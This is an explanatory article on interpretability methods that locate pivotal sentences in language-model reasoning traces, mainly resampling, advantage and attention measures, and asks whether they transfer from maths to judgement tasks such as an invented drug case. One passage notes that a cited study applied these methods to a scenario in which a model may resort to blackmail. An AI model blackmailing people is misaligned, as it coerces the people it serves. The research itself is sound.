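# Do tools that find pivotal reasoning steps work on both procedural and open-ended tasks?

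## Reasoning traces, the tools that read them, and kinds of task

Large language models usually write out some working before they answer a hard question. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a model's traces for ten hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences. Only a few sentences in a trace seem to change its conclusion, and several groups have built tools to find them. They validated most of these tools on mathematics, where answers can be checked. It is much less clear how well the tools work on a court case, a moral dilemma or a research plan.

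### How a model produces a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole output as a product:

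$$P(\text{output} \mid X) = P(y_1 \mid X)\cdot P(y_2 \mid X, y_1)\cdot P(y_3 \mid X, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $y_1$ is the first token of the output, $y_2$ the second, and so on. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Because the model samples each token at random, the same prompt can lead to different traces and different answers. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far, so a researcher can cut a trace at any point and have the model continue it a hundred times, or alter a sentence and see what the model writes next. Each completion sampled from such a point to the end is called a rollout.

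While it computes those probabilities, the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token and updates the list layer by layer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a fairly small Google model with 42 layers and 3,584 activations per token at each layer. Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives the earlier tokens weights that determine how much information it takes from each. An earlier sentence can affect a later one only through attention, either directly or through the sentences in between.

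*Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), separates implicit reasoning, which happens inside the activations and never appears in the text, from explicit reasoning, which the model writes down. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take implicitly, but it can get past this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. The survey also reports a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in which a written chain of thought helped mainly on mathematics and symbolic logic, with much smaller or even negative effects elsewhere. So researchers validated their tools on the kinds of task where the trace probably contributes most to the answer.

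### Steps, and what makes one pivotal

Identifying which parts of a trace matter requires first splitting it into steps. Bogdan and colleagues split traces into sentences, arguing that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, split them at blank lines, which gives paragraphs. The choice affects the results because a paragraph can contain both a mistake and its correction, so counts of important steps from the two studies are not directly comparable.

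A step is pivotal if it changes the outcome markedly. Du and colleagues make this precise with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability of a chosen outcome when the model continues from the text $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability when it continues from $s$ followed by the step $a$. Suppose 40 of 100 rollouts from just before a sentence end in the answer 19, and 85 of 100 from just after it do. The sentence's estimated advantage is then $0.85 - 0.40 = 0.45$. Du and colleagues count a step as consequential if they are 95% confident that the absolute value of its advantage is greater than 0.1.

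The "chosen outcome" can be either the correct answer or whatever answer the original trace reached. The second option needs no answer key, so one can look for the sentence that pushed a model towards "guilty" without knowing whether that verdict was right.

### The families of tool

Resampling tools, as in the example above, generate many rollouts from just before and just after a step and compare the outcomes. They don't need access to the model's internals, but they use a lot of compute. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a 144-sentence trace takes more than 14,000 completions.

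Attention measures use the model's internals. Some record how strongly later sentences attend to a given step. Others block attention to the step and record how the probabilities of the later text change.

A researcher can also corrupt a step (for instance, by changing a 2 to a 7), delete the rest of the trace, and have the model continue from there. If this makes the final answer wrong, the step was load-bearing, meaning its content constrained the answer.

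The simplest approach is to have a second language model read the trace and pick out the steps that look important. This is only useful if the wording of a step reveals the role it played.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as the verdict the model currently leans towards. Circuit tracing goes further and follows a computation through the model's components. Jia and Mu describe circuit tracing as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples.

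These tools don't all measure the same thing, so two of them can give different results for the same step and both be correct. For example, if the step is a routine calculation that the model would do whichever way the trace went, corrupting it may ruin the answer, but resampling it will hardly matter because the model will write an equivalent calculation. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

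### Procedural, judgement and open-ended tasks

The kinds of task differ in whether anyone can check the answer, how many outputs are acceptable, and whether there is a known method.

| Kind of task | Can anyone check the answer? | Acceptable outputs | Known method? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedural | Yes | One value, or anything that passes a fixed test | Yes | Count the binary digits of a hexadecimal number |
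| Judgement | Not conclusively | One of a few verdicts or actions, and reasonable people may differ on which | No agreed one | Decide whether a defendant is guilty |
| Open-ended | No | Many | No | Write a short story |

The procedural example comes from Bogdan and colleagues, who asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The number is 419,430 in decimal and takes 19 binary digits, which anyone can check by redoing the conversion.

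One judgement task is an invented court case from *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day student project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz. Police find 47 grams of cocaine and distribution paraphernalia in Steven Brooks's flat. Above 28 grams, the law presumes that he meant to sell unless he can rebut it. Brooks says that he bought in bulk for a discount and uses 3 to 4 grams a day. The model must answer "guilty" or "innocent", so its answers are easy to count, but there is no answer key. Because a language model made up the case, there are also no facts outside the indictment to discover.

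A short story is open-ended in a stronger sense. Two good ones may have nothing in common.

Majumdar offers an exact way to think about checkability. Let $Y$ be the target output, $H(Y)$ the uncertainty about it before anyone sees the prompt $X$, and $I(X;Y)$ the part of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. The best reliability that any model can reach is then $R^* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)$, and the shortfall splits in two:

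$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

The term $\delta_r$ covers missing information that someone could supply, and $\delta_u$ covers subjective matters that have no fixed value. Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither gap, so Majumdar calls them fully verifiable. Medical diagnosis is "ideally verifiable" because more tests could in principle settle it. Creative writing and open-ended advice are unverifiable because $\delta_u$ is above zero. Court cases seem to have both gaps, since a real court could hear another witness but would still have to decide how much doubt is too much. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise places ethical deliberation among the tasks with no ground truth to check against.

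The number of acceptable outputs a task has doesn't determine whether they can be checked. Many different programs can meet one specification, and a test suite can check each of them. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, says that, as a rule of thumb, a task is well specified if two experts who read its description would write checking programs that accept the same outputs. "Write a short story" falls far short of this standard.

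The three kinds don't cover every task. A trivia question has a checkable answer but involves recall more than method. Checkable answers also vary in how hard they are to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) orders tasks partly by this difficulty, from facts, where a lookup exposes an error, to linear systems, where substitution into one equation exposes a wrong solution, to open questions, where no check exposes a wrong answer. One kind of task can also be turned into another. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes a training method that shows a model two responses to an open-ended prompt and has it pick the better one, a choice that has a right answer by construction. But choosing between two essays is a different task from writing one, and the same steps may not be pivotal in both.

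### A warning about the term "open-ended"

Papers often call a task open-ended only because the model writes out its answer instead of choosing from a list. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, scramble the words of finished traces and measure how well a model can still answer from them. They first test multiple-choice questions, then what they call open-ended mathematical tasks, which are GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-Hard (difficult mathematics problems). Every problem in both sets has a correct answer, so here they count as procedural tasks with free-form answers. A result that carries over from multiple choice to GSM8K is therefore no evidence about stories or research plans.

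### Difficulty for the model

Difficulty is a separate dimension, and it depends on the model as well as the task. Jia and Mu inferred it from accuracy. Gemma-2-9B-IT answered 86.5% of GSM8K correctly, 74.8% of MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects) and 57.9% of BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning puzzles). All three might be easy for a stronger model.

Difficulty alone can change how many pivotal steps there are. If every rollout ends in the same answer, no step can change the outcome. Within mathematics, Du and colleagues found that almost every response to the hardest competition problems had at least one consequential step, while the share was lower on GSM8K and another easier set. Someone who compared easy arithmetic with hard moral dilemmas might well find more pivotal steps in the dilemmas, possibly only because the dilemmas are harder.

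Judgement tasks can't be matched on accuracy, and the nearest substitute is how evenly the model's verdicts split. JeaniceK and colleagues sampled ten traces for each of 92 cases and focused on the 18 cases in which three to seven traces ended in "guilty". Bogdan and colleagues had similarly chosen mathematics problems that their model solved 25–75% of the time. The two selections are only roughly comparable, because an even split on a mathematics problem means that the model often makes mistakes, while an even split on a court case may just mean that the evidence is balanced.

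### Has the tool failed, or is the task different?

Bogdan and colleagues found that pivotal sentences in mathematics tend to be ones that plan or backtrack. JeaniceK and colleagues adapted the same resampling code to court cases and found that the pivotal sentences were mostly ones that recall facts. This difference could mean that the tool flags the wrong sentences in legal reasoning, or that it works and verdicts depend more on facts than on plans. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect the latter, because mathematics needs a strict sequence of planned steps, while a legal judgement has to bring many facts together.

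That is plausible, but the category counts can't establish it. The models spent much of each trace recalling facts, so even sentences picked at random would often have been fact sentences. The categories also came from work on mathematics, where "fact retrieval" includes recalling a formula. Restating that Brooks had 47 grams of cocaine gets the same label, though it may serve quite a different purpose.

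The most direct evidence that a tool works on a new task comes from changing the steps it flags. If this affects the outcome more than changing other steps does, the tool has found pivotal steps, whatever category they belong to. Resampling already intervenes in this way, so the doubts about it are limited to whether fresh rollouts give the same result and whether the researchers sorted the outcomes properly. Attention measures, text judges and probes have a much greater need for a separate check of this kind.

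A second source of evidence is convergent validity, which means agreement between different measures meant to capture the same thing. If resampling and attention blocking, which rest on different assumptions, pick out the same fact sentences in a court case, the result is harder to attribute to a flaw in either tool. Disagreement is harder to interpret, partly because the tools measure somewhat different things. Even in mathematics, Bogdan and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.20 between those two measures of how sentences affect one another (1 would be perfect agreement). A low correlation on court cases would therefore not show that a tool had failed there. To judge that, one would need correlations for both kinds of task, from the same model and at similar difficulty. JeaniceK and colleagues found little overlap between their measures, but they used different measures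 on different models, so their result doesn't settle the matter.

Task transfer means that a tool keeps its accuracy on a kind of task other than the one it was validated on. Testing for it requires a definite target to check the tool's output against. JeaniceK and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's forced answer, which is the verdict it would give if they stopped its trace early and made it commit. The best probe predicted the forced answer correctly up to 95% of the time on new court cases, but results on other kinds of judgement were mixed to poor. These weaker results look like a failure of the tool because the probes, unlike the finding about fact sentences, had a definite target.

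Open-ended tasks have no ready-made outcome to compare. Resampling measures how often rollouts reach the same outcome, and two rollouts of a short story almost never do. Someone must first decide which stories count as the same, and a poor choice could make a tool look better or worse than it is.

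## Finding pivotal steps by resampling the trace

Bogdan and colleagues resample a trace one sentence at a time. For a sentence $S_i$ the procedure goes like this:

1. Split the trace into sentences $S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_M$.
2. Cut the trace just before $S_i$ and have the model continue 100 times. Each rollout starts with a replacement sentence, $T_i$, and ends with an answer.
3. Cut the trace just after $S_i$ and have the model continue another 100 times.
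4. Discard the rollouts from step 2 in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$.
5. Compare the answers from the remaining rollouts with the answers from step 3.

Rollouts from just after one sentence are also rollouts from just before the next, so each batch of 100 serves twice.

Step 4 requires comparing the meanings of sentences. Bogdan and colleagues used a small embedding model, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (384 in this case) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. The researchers treated a replacement as different if its similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median for all pairs of originals and replacements in their data. This threshold guaranteed that about half of all replacements would count as different.

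Step 5 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The sum runs over all answers $a$. The divergence is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is infinite if some answer occurs under $P$ but never under $Q$. This can easily happen with 100 rollouts, so in practice the counts need a little smoothing.

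### Three measures of importance

Bogdan and colleagues compare three measures built on this divergence. The oldest, forced-answer importance, relies on forced answers, 100 of them after each sentence. If $F_i$ is the forced answer after sentence $i$, then

$$\text{forced-answer importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(F_{i-1}) \,\|\, p(F_i)\,]$$

Resampling importance lets the model reason to the end. Write $A_{S_i}$ for the final answer when the trace contains $S_i$ and $A'_{S_i}$ for the final answer when the model has replaced it:

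$$\text{resampling importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(A'_{S_i}) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,]$$

Counterfactual importance adds the filter from step 4, where $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from":

$$\text{counterfactual importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,]$$

The filter matters most when the context nearly dictates the next sentence. Suppose that 90 of 100 replacements just reword the original. The rollouts "without" the sentence are then mostly rollouts with it, and the two distributions look alike however much the sentence matters. One can put a bound on this. If a share $\pi$ of the replacements are rewordings, and rewordings lead to the same answers as the original, the convexity of the divergence gives

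$$\text{resampling importance} \le (1-\pi) \times \text{counterfactual importance}$$

When $\pi = 0.9$, resampling importance is at most a tenth of counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of sentences that recur in similar words. The bound implies that it underestimates their importance instead, although random noise can make an importance of zero look positive.

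The filter also reduces the sample. In the example above it leaves ten rollouts, which are too few to estimate the distribution of answers well. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten different replacements remain. The problem is worse for calculations than for planning sentences and expressions of doubt, because the model varied its calculations much less.

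### Results on mathematics problems

The main experiments used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Bogdan and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and chose ten that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem, they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer, 20 traces in all. They ignored everything after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

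GPT-4o then labelled each sentence by its function. About a third of sentences were "active computation" (algebra and arithmetic), a fifth were "fact retrieval", 15.5% were "plan generation" and 14% "uncertainty management", which includes backtracking. The rest were a few rarer types.

Forced-answer importance was highest for active computation. Counterfactual importance was highest for plan generation and uncertainty management, with computation and fact retrieval lower.

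Both results make sense given how the measures work. If the model has to answer immediately, a plan it hasn't carried out yet is of little use. The forced answer changes only once the calculation is written out, so the calculation scores higher than the plan. If the model can go on reasoning, the plan already determines which calculation will follow, so replacing one line of that calculation changes little.

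Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling with a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and found the same ordering of types. Because they used the same ten problems, this is evidence that the pattern holds for more than one model, but not that it holds for other problems.

### The base-16 example

The question about the hexadecimal number 66666 shows how the two measures can give different results within one trace. The model starts by recalling that each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, or bits, and multiplies five by four to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in four-bit form and a zero at the front of a number doesn't count. The first digit therefore contributes three bits, and the other four contribute four each.

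Doubts about the answer first appear in sentence 9, and sentence 12 raises the question of whether a leading zero could affect the count. Yet the share of rollouts that end in the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 13 introduces a different method, converting the number to decimal and then finding how many bits that value needs. The share of correct rollouts jumps at this sentence, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

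The later steps are routine. The model computes 419,430 (sentence 33), notes that this lies between $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ and $2^{19} = 524{,}288$, and concludes that the number has 19 bits (sentence 41). It then notices the conflict with 20 bits, checks its arithmetic, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros explain the difference. Forced answers do not reveal the role of sentence 13 because the model has not converted anything yet.

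Bogdan and colleagues list five of the sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to the right answer, and in both the model set out to convert the number. One of these two explicitly mentions decimal and means almost the same as the original sentence, which illustrates why the procedure needs a filter. Of the three that led to a wrong answer, one began by noting that 6 is 0110 in binary. That fact explains the mistake, but the model didn't use it.

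A person reading the trace might well have picked sentence 12, which mentions the leading zero, or sentence 66, which gives the explanation. In an Alignment Forum post, Bogdan and Macar warn that readers who judge importance by eye will often miss the sentences that matter most.

The same rollouts can also show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues define the importance of $S_i$ for a later sentence $F$ as

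$$P(F \text{ occurs} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(F \text{ occurs} \mid S_i \text{ replaced by something different})$$

where $F$ "occurs" if some sentence in the rollout is at least 0.8 similar to it. One of their problems asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. In the incorrect trace the model counts 48 fours in the units place, one too few, and arrives at a difference of 89 when the answer is 90. It then remarks that the difference seems large, which raises the probability of a later sentence about going through each step again by 0.32. Near the end it decides to check the hundreds place once more, and this raises the probability of its (wrong) final answer by 0.41. Here the checking mostly helped the model settle on a mistake.

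### When a removed step comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't always remove its content from the trace. In the base-16 trace, the model computes $6 \times 65{,}536 = 393{,}216$ in sentence 23 and repeats the calculation in sentence 50 while checking its work. If the model replaces the first calculation but still writes the second, the replacement will seem to make no difference.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by removing a sentence repeatedly. They resample from the position of $S_i$ and find the sentence in the new continuation that is most similar to $S_i$. If it is similar enough, they resample from that sentence's position. They repeat this until no similar sentence appears or they reach a maximum number of rounds. The content's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

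The rollouts from which the content has disappeared completely give a stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,]$$

This measure differs from counterfactual importance only in its condition, which requires every later sentence $T_j$, as well as the immediate replacement, to differ in meaning from $S_i$. Macar and colleagues developed it for a scenario in which a model may resort to blackmail. Unlike ordinary counterfactual importance, it separated planning sentences from other kinds in that scenario.

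However, the condition selects rollouts by what happens after the replacement, which may be tied to the answer for other reasons. For example, rollouts that never contain anything like "so the number of bits is 19" will mostly be the ones that ended in a different answer. That sentence would get a very high score even if it only reported a result the model had already reached. The measure is safer for sentences whose content could be present or absent regardless of the final answer, such as a remark about the problem's difficulty.

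A researcher can also change a trace by inserting a handwritten sentence, but the model might never have written such a sentence itself. Macar and colleagues call such edits off-policy, and call a change on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point. They compared the two on MATH problems by looking at the text just before and after each insertion. Handwritten sentences changed the model's plan 64.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for resampled ones, and had no effect only 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3%. But resampled sentences had a slightly larger effect on average, scoring 3.84 on a 0–5 scale, compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. In the decision scenarios, the model ignored resampled sentences least often. So the case for resampling over hand editing seems weaker in mathematics than in the decision tasks, at least for these local effects.

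### Advantage

Divergence shows that a step changed the answers, but not whether it made a particular answer more likely. The sign of the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, shows whether the step made a chosen outcome more or less likely. Du and colleagues call it self-advantage when the chosen outcome is the trace's final answer.

$V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over all the steps that the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. The advantages of those steps, averaged with the same weights, must therefore be zero, so a step can only have a large positive advantage if the model could have written something worse.

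Also, the probability after one step is the probability before the next, so $Q(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1})$ and the advantages along a trace of $T$ steps add up to the total change:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{T+1}) - V(s_1)$$

With self-advantage, the probability of the model's final answer is close to 1 by the end of the trace. If the model already had a 95% chance of giving that answer before it wrote anything, the steps can add only about 0.05 in total. In that case, there can be a pivotal step only if the probability falls at some point and then recovers.

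In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study the same quantity with the correct answer as the outcome. They call the value $V(s)$ of a partial trace its potential and estimate it from 128 rollouts. They prove that, averaged over traces that end correctly, the potential never falls as the trace gets longer. But depending on the model, the potential rose steadily in only 15–45% of individual correct traces for problems from AIME 2024, a hard competition for American school students. Between 36% and 62% of these traces contained a sharp rise, and between 5% and 41% a sharp drop.

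Some rises in the potential have an obvious cause. In one trace, it rose when the model identified a problem's symmetry in $x$ and $y$, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. Other rises came at steps that look trivial to a human reader. In up to 20% of correct traces, the potential stayed near zero until close to the end and then rose sharply, which Bachmann and colleagues attribute mostly to lucky guesses. Such a guess is pivotal, but a reader can't learn from it how to solve the problem.

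They also gave weaker models partial traces from strong models. As little as 20% of a trace let the weaker model solve problems it could not solve before, so the useful content in these traces must be partly independent of the model that wrote it.

### Telling a pivotal step from noise

Rollouts are random, so the estimated probabilities change from step to step even if nothing important happens. Du and colleagues drew 50 rollouts at each step. When the probabilities are near one half, a standard test comparing two steps with that many rollouts detects a difference 80% of the time only if it is about 0.28 or more. They would have needed 392 rollouts per step to detect a difference of 0.1 as reliably.

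The same formula gives about 0.20 for two batches of 100, which Bogdan and colleagues use, and somewhat more after the filter removes half of one batch. Their averages for sentence types are therefore more reliable than the score of any one sentence, unless the change is as large as the one at sentence 13.

Du and colleagues get around the problem by pooling neighbouring steps. They assume that the probability stays flat for a stretch, jumps, and stays flat again. A stretch of 25 steps then provides 1,250 rollouts for estimating one probability. If $K$ of the $N$ rollouts in a stretch reach the chosen outcome, its cost is

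$$C = -\left[K \ln \hat{p} + (N-K)\ln(1-\hat{p})\right], \qquad \hat{p} = K/N$$

The cost is low if one probability fits the whole stretch well. An algorithm finds the boundaries, or changepoints, that minimize the total cost plus a fixed penalty for each boundary. Without the penalty, it would add a boundary wherever the noise happened to shift. Du and colleagues set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated flat traces would get any boundary.

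A boundary shows only that something changed, so they test the size of the change separately. They use the pooled counts to compute how likely each possible jump is, then apply their 95% criterion for a change of more than 0.1. They also require enough evidence to place the jump at a single step. Of the 17,310 boundaries the algorithm proposed for self-advantage, 10,061 met the size criterion and 7,563 also met the location requirement. The median jump among those 7,563 was about 0.31, well above the 0.1 threshold.

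To check the labels, Du and colleagues randomly split the rollouts into two halves, identified consequential steps using one half, and tested them on the other. Between 97% and 99% of these steps replicated, compared with 10–36% of the steps flagged by an ordinary step-by-step test. This is strong evidence that the labels are repeatable.

However, the assumption of flat stretches can fail. In simulations where the probability climbed evenly over five steps, the method labelled one step as consequential 81% of the time, even though no single step was responsible. Du and colleagues estimate that 4–13% of real traces contain such a climb, with the highest share among long traces.

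### How rare pivotal steps are, and which types lead

Du and colleagues ran small Qwen3 models from Alibaba on 30 problems from each of six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to three years of AIME. These models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write much longer traces. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8% of steps were consequential with the mode off, compared with about 0.5% with it on. The gap per trace was much smaller, with about 1.3 consequential steps with the mode off and 0.8 with it on. Thinking mode seems mostly to add steps that don't change the trace's direction.

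The sum of advantages above mostly explains why traces for harder problems are more likely to contain a consequential step. On an easy problem, the model has probably reached its answer before it writes the first step, so no step can add much.

Better models, like easier problems, leave fewer pivotal steps to find. Du and colleagues found that a correct answer was more likely than not at every step in 24% of responses from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, and in 61% with it on. Finding pivotal steps in a stronger model therefore requires harder problems.

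Their results on step types agree only partly with those of Bogdan and colleagues. In correct responses, the types most often consequential were uncertainty management and self-checking with thinking off, and active computation and uncertainty management with thinking on. In incorrect responses, the most often consequential type was stating the final answer, which suggests that the model often made up a wrong answer at the last moment.

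Uncertainty management does well in both studies, but planning leads in only one, and computation does much better with Du and colleagues' thinking model than it did under counterfactual importance. The results may differ because Du and colleagues used smaller models, longer steps and no filter for meaning, and because they counted how often a step type passed a threshold, while Bogdan and colleagues averaged a divergence. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them matters.

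The ranking of step types also depends on the benchmark. For the thinking model's correct answers, uncertainty management ranked first on both AIME sets that Du and colleagues tested, but active computation ranked first on GSM8K. The top type changed even though all the problems were mathematical and the model and tool were the same. If planning matters less in court cases than in Bogdan and colleagues' ten problems, the difference may therefore have little to do with law.

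Some traces have no pivotal step. In 59% of the cases where the thinking model went wrong, its wrong answer became more likely gradually, with no single step accounting for half of the increase. The increase was sudden in only 24%.

### Where the measures disagree

Suppose a problem has three possible answers, and without a certain step the model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows three effects the step could have.

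| Probabilities with the step | Divergence (nats) | Advantage for the first answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.05, 0.45 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.18, 0.12 | 0.087 | +0.2 |
| 0.3, 0.42, 0.28 | 0.087 | −0.2 |

In the top row, the step moves 0.25 of the total probability from the second answer to the third. The divergence is $0.3\ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.45) \approx 0.375$, by far the largest in the table, yet the advantage for the first answer is zero. If the first answer is correct, the step has only moved probability from one wrong answer to another. The other two rows have the same divergence as each other, although the step makes the first answer more likely in one and less likely in the other.

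Du and colleagues criticise divergence because it has no direction and because changes among answers that nobody cares about can inflate it. The second objection is fair when one answer is correct and the rest are simply wrong, but much weaker when every outcome matters. For example, if the outcomes were "acquit", "convict of possession" and "convict of intent to sell", a step that moved probability from the second to the third would be very important, but an analysis based only on the probability of acquittal would miss it.

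Advantage depends heavily on which outcome one chooses. In the same set of about 1,800 responses from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, Du and colleagues found 2,425 consequential steps when the outcome was the answer the trace had reached, but only 800 when it was the correct answer. Many steps evidently moved the model from one wrong answer to another.

Advantage and counterfactual importance can also disagree about steps that the model nearly always writes. Say the model writes a certain step 90% of the time and then reaches the answer with probability 0.9, but reaches it with probability only 0.4 after any other step. The probability before the step is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.85$, so the advantage is just 0.05 and the step falls below the threshold. Compared with its alternatives, though, it makes a difference of 0.5. Du and colleagues prove the general relation,

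$$A_{\text{LOO}}(s,a) = \frac{A(s,a)}{1-\pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes step $a$ next and $A_{\text{LOO}}$ is the "leave-one-out" advantage, the difference between this step and the average alternative. They didn't test it in experiments, because one would first have to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

They don't regard the low score as a mistake, because they think a step the model was almost certain to write adds nothing to what one could already predict. That is reasonable if the aim is to find where a trace could have gone either way. Finding the steps the answer depends on would require the leave-one-out version or counterfactual importance.

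### Choices made for mathematics

These formulas require a trace, a way to split it into steps, and a way to group the final outputs, none of which is specific to mathematics. However, several of the settings used with them come from mathematical work, and Bogdan and Macar list how pivotal steps vary across problem domains as an open question.

Choosing the problems required an answer key. The choice also depended on the model, since a larger one might solve the same problems every time. Even the types of step are specific to the domain. Bogdan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to label steps as an expert in how language models solve mathematics problems, and Macar and colleagues created new types for their blackmail scenario.

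Splitting a trace into sentences works well if each sentence makes one point, as in "So, 6×65536=393216". In an argument about guilt, a single point may take several sentences, and replacing just one of them could leave the point intact. Du and colleagues used paragraphs for mathematics but switched to sentences when they tried their method on moral anecdotes.

The similarity threshold is probably the setting most likely to cause problems. The value of 0.8 is the median for one embedding model on one set of mathematical traces, so with other text the filter could keep far more or far fewer than half of the replacements. Recomputing the median would fix the proportion, but the embedding model may well still score sentences with opposite meanings as similar. For example, "He meant to sell the cocaine" and "he did not mean to sell the cocaine" share nearly all their words. If they score as similar,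 the filter would discard the second as a rewording of the first, even though that replacement would show whether the sentence mattered.

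## Finding pivotal steps from attention

Resampling one trace takes thousands of completions. Studying attention takes far less compute, because the model computes attention weights whenever it processes a trace. Bogdan and colleagues tried two measures on the 20 mathematics traces they had resampled. One is based on how much attention a sentence receives, and the other on blocking that attention.

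### Receiver heads

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, or 1,920 heads in total. At each token, a head spreads weights that sum to 1 over the text so far. Bogdan and colleagues average a head's weights over all pairs of tokens between two sentences to measure how much the later sentence attends to the earlier one. They then average over later sentences to get the attention each sentence receives, leaving out roughly the next four so that the score reflects long-range connections.

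Some heads spread their attention widely, while others return again and again to the same few sentences. To tell them apart, Bogdan and colleagues use kurtosis, a standard measure of how far extreme values dominate a distribution:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{v_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $v_i$ is the attention that sentence $i$ receives from the head, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all $n$ sentences. The kurtosis would be about 98 if one of 100 sentences received all the attention, and 1 if 50 received equal shares and the other 50 received nothing. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from the top 16 of these heads.

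Sentences that plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work had the highest receiver-head scores, and sentences that carry out computation had low ones. In the base-16 trace, the receiver heads attend strongly to sentence 20 ("Let me compute each term"), sentence 34, which introduces the formula for the number of bits, and sentence 46, which starts a check of the calculations. Each begins a block of work, but a sentence can do that without affecting the answer much. The plan to convert the number to decimal came before sentence 20, and resampling traces it to sentence 13. Self-checking sentences also have high receiver-head scores but fairly low counterfactual importance.

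### Attention suppression

Heavy attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence had any effect. To test for an effect, Bogdan and colleagues run the model over the finished trace again while preventing all later tokens from attending to one sentence $S_i$, in every head and layer. For each later token $t$ they compute $D_t$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. The effect on a later sentence $S_j$ is the average of the logarithms:

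$$\text{effect}(S_i \to S_j) = \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{t \in S_j} \ln D_t$$

where $|S_j|$ is the number of tokens in $S_j$.

The main difference between suppression and resampling is that suppression leaves the text unchanged. If a plan leads to a calculation and the calculation leads to an answer, resampling the plan can change everything after it. Suppressing the plan leaves the calculation in place, so the model can still use it to predict the answer. Bogdan and colleagues therefore describe suppression as a measure of direct effects and resampling as a measure of total effects.

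In the base-16 trace, attention suppression connects sentence 12, which raises the possibility of a leading zero, to sentence 43, which gives the conflicting answer of 19 bits, and to sentence 66, which explains the conflict. It also connects the decimal value in sentence 32 to the later decision to check it. These links show how the model corrected itself. Sentence 13, which stands out under resampling, is in none of the links that Bogdan and colleagues describe.

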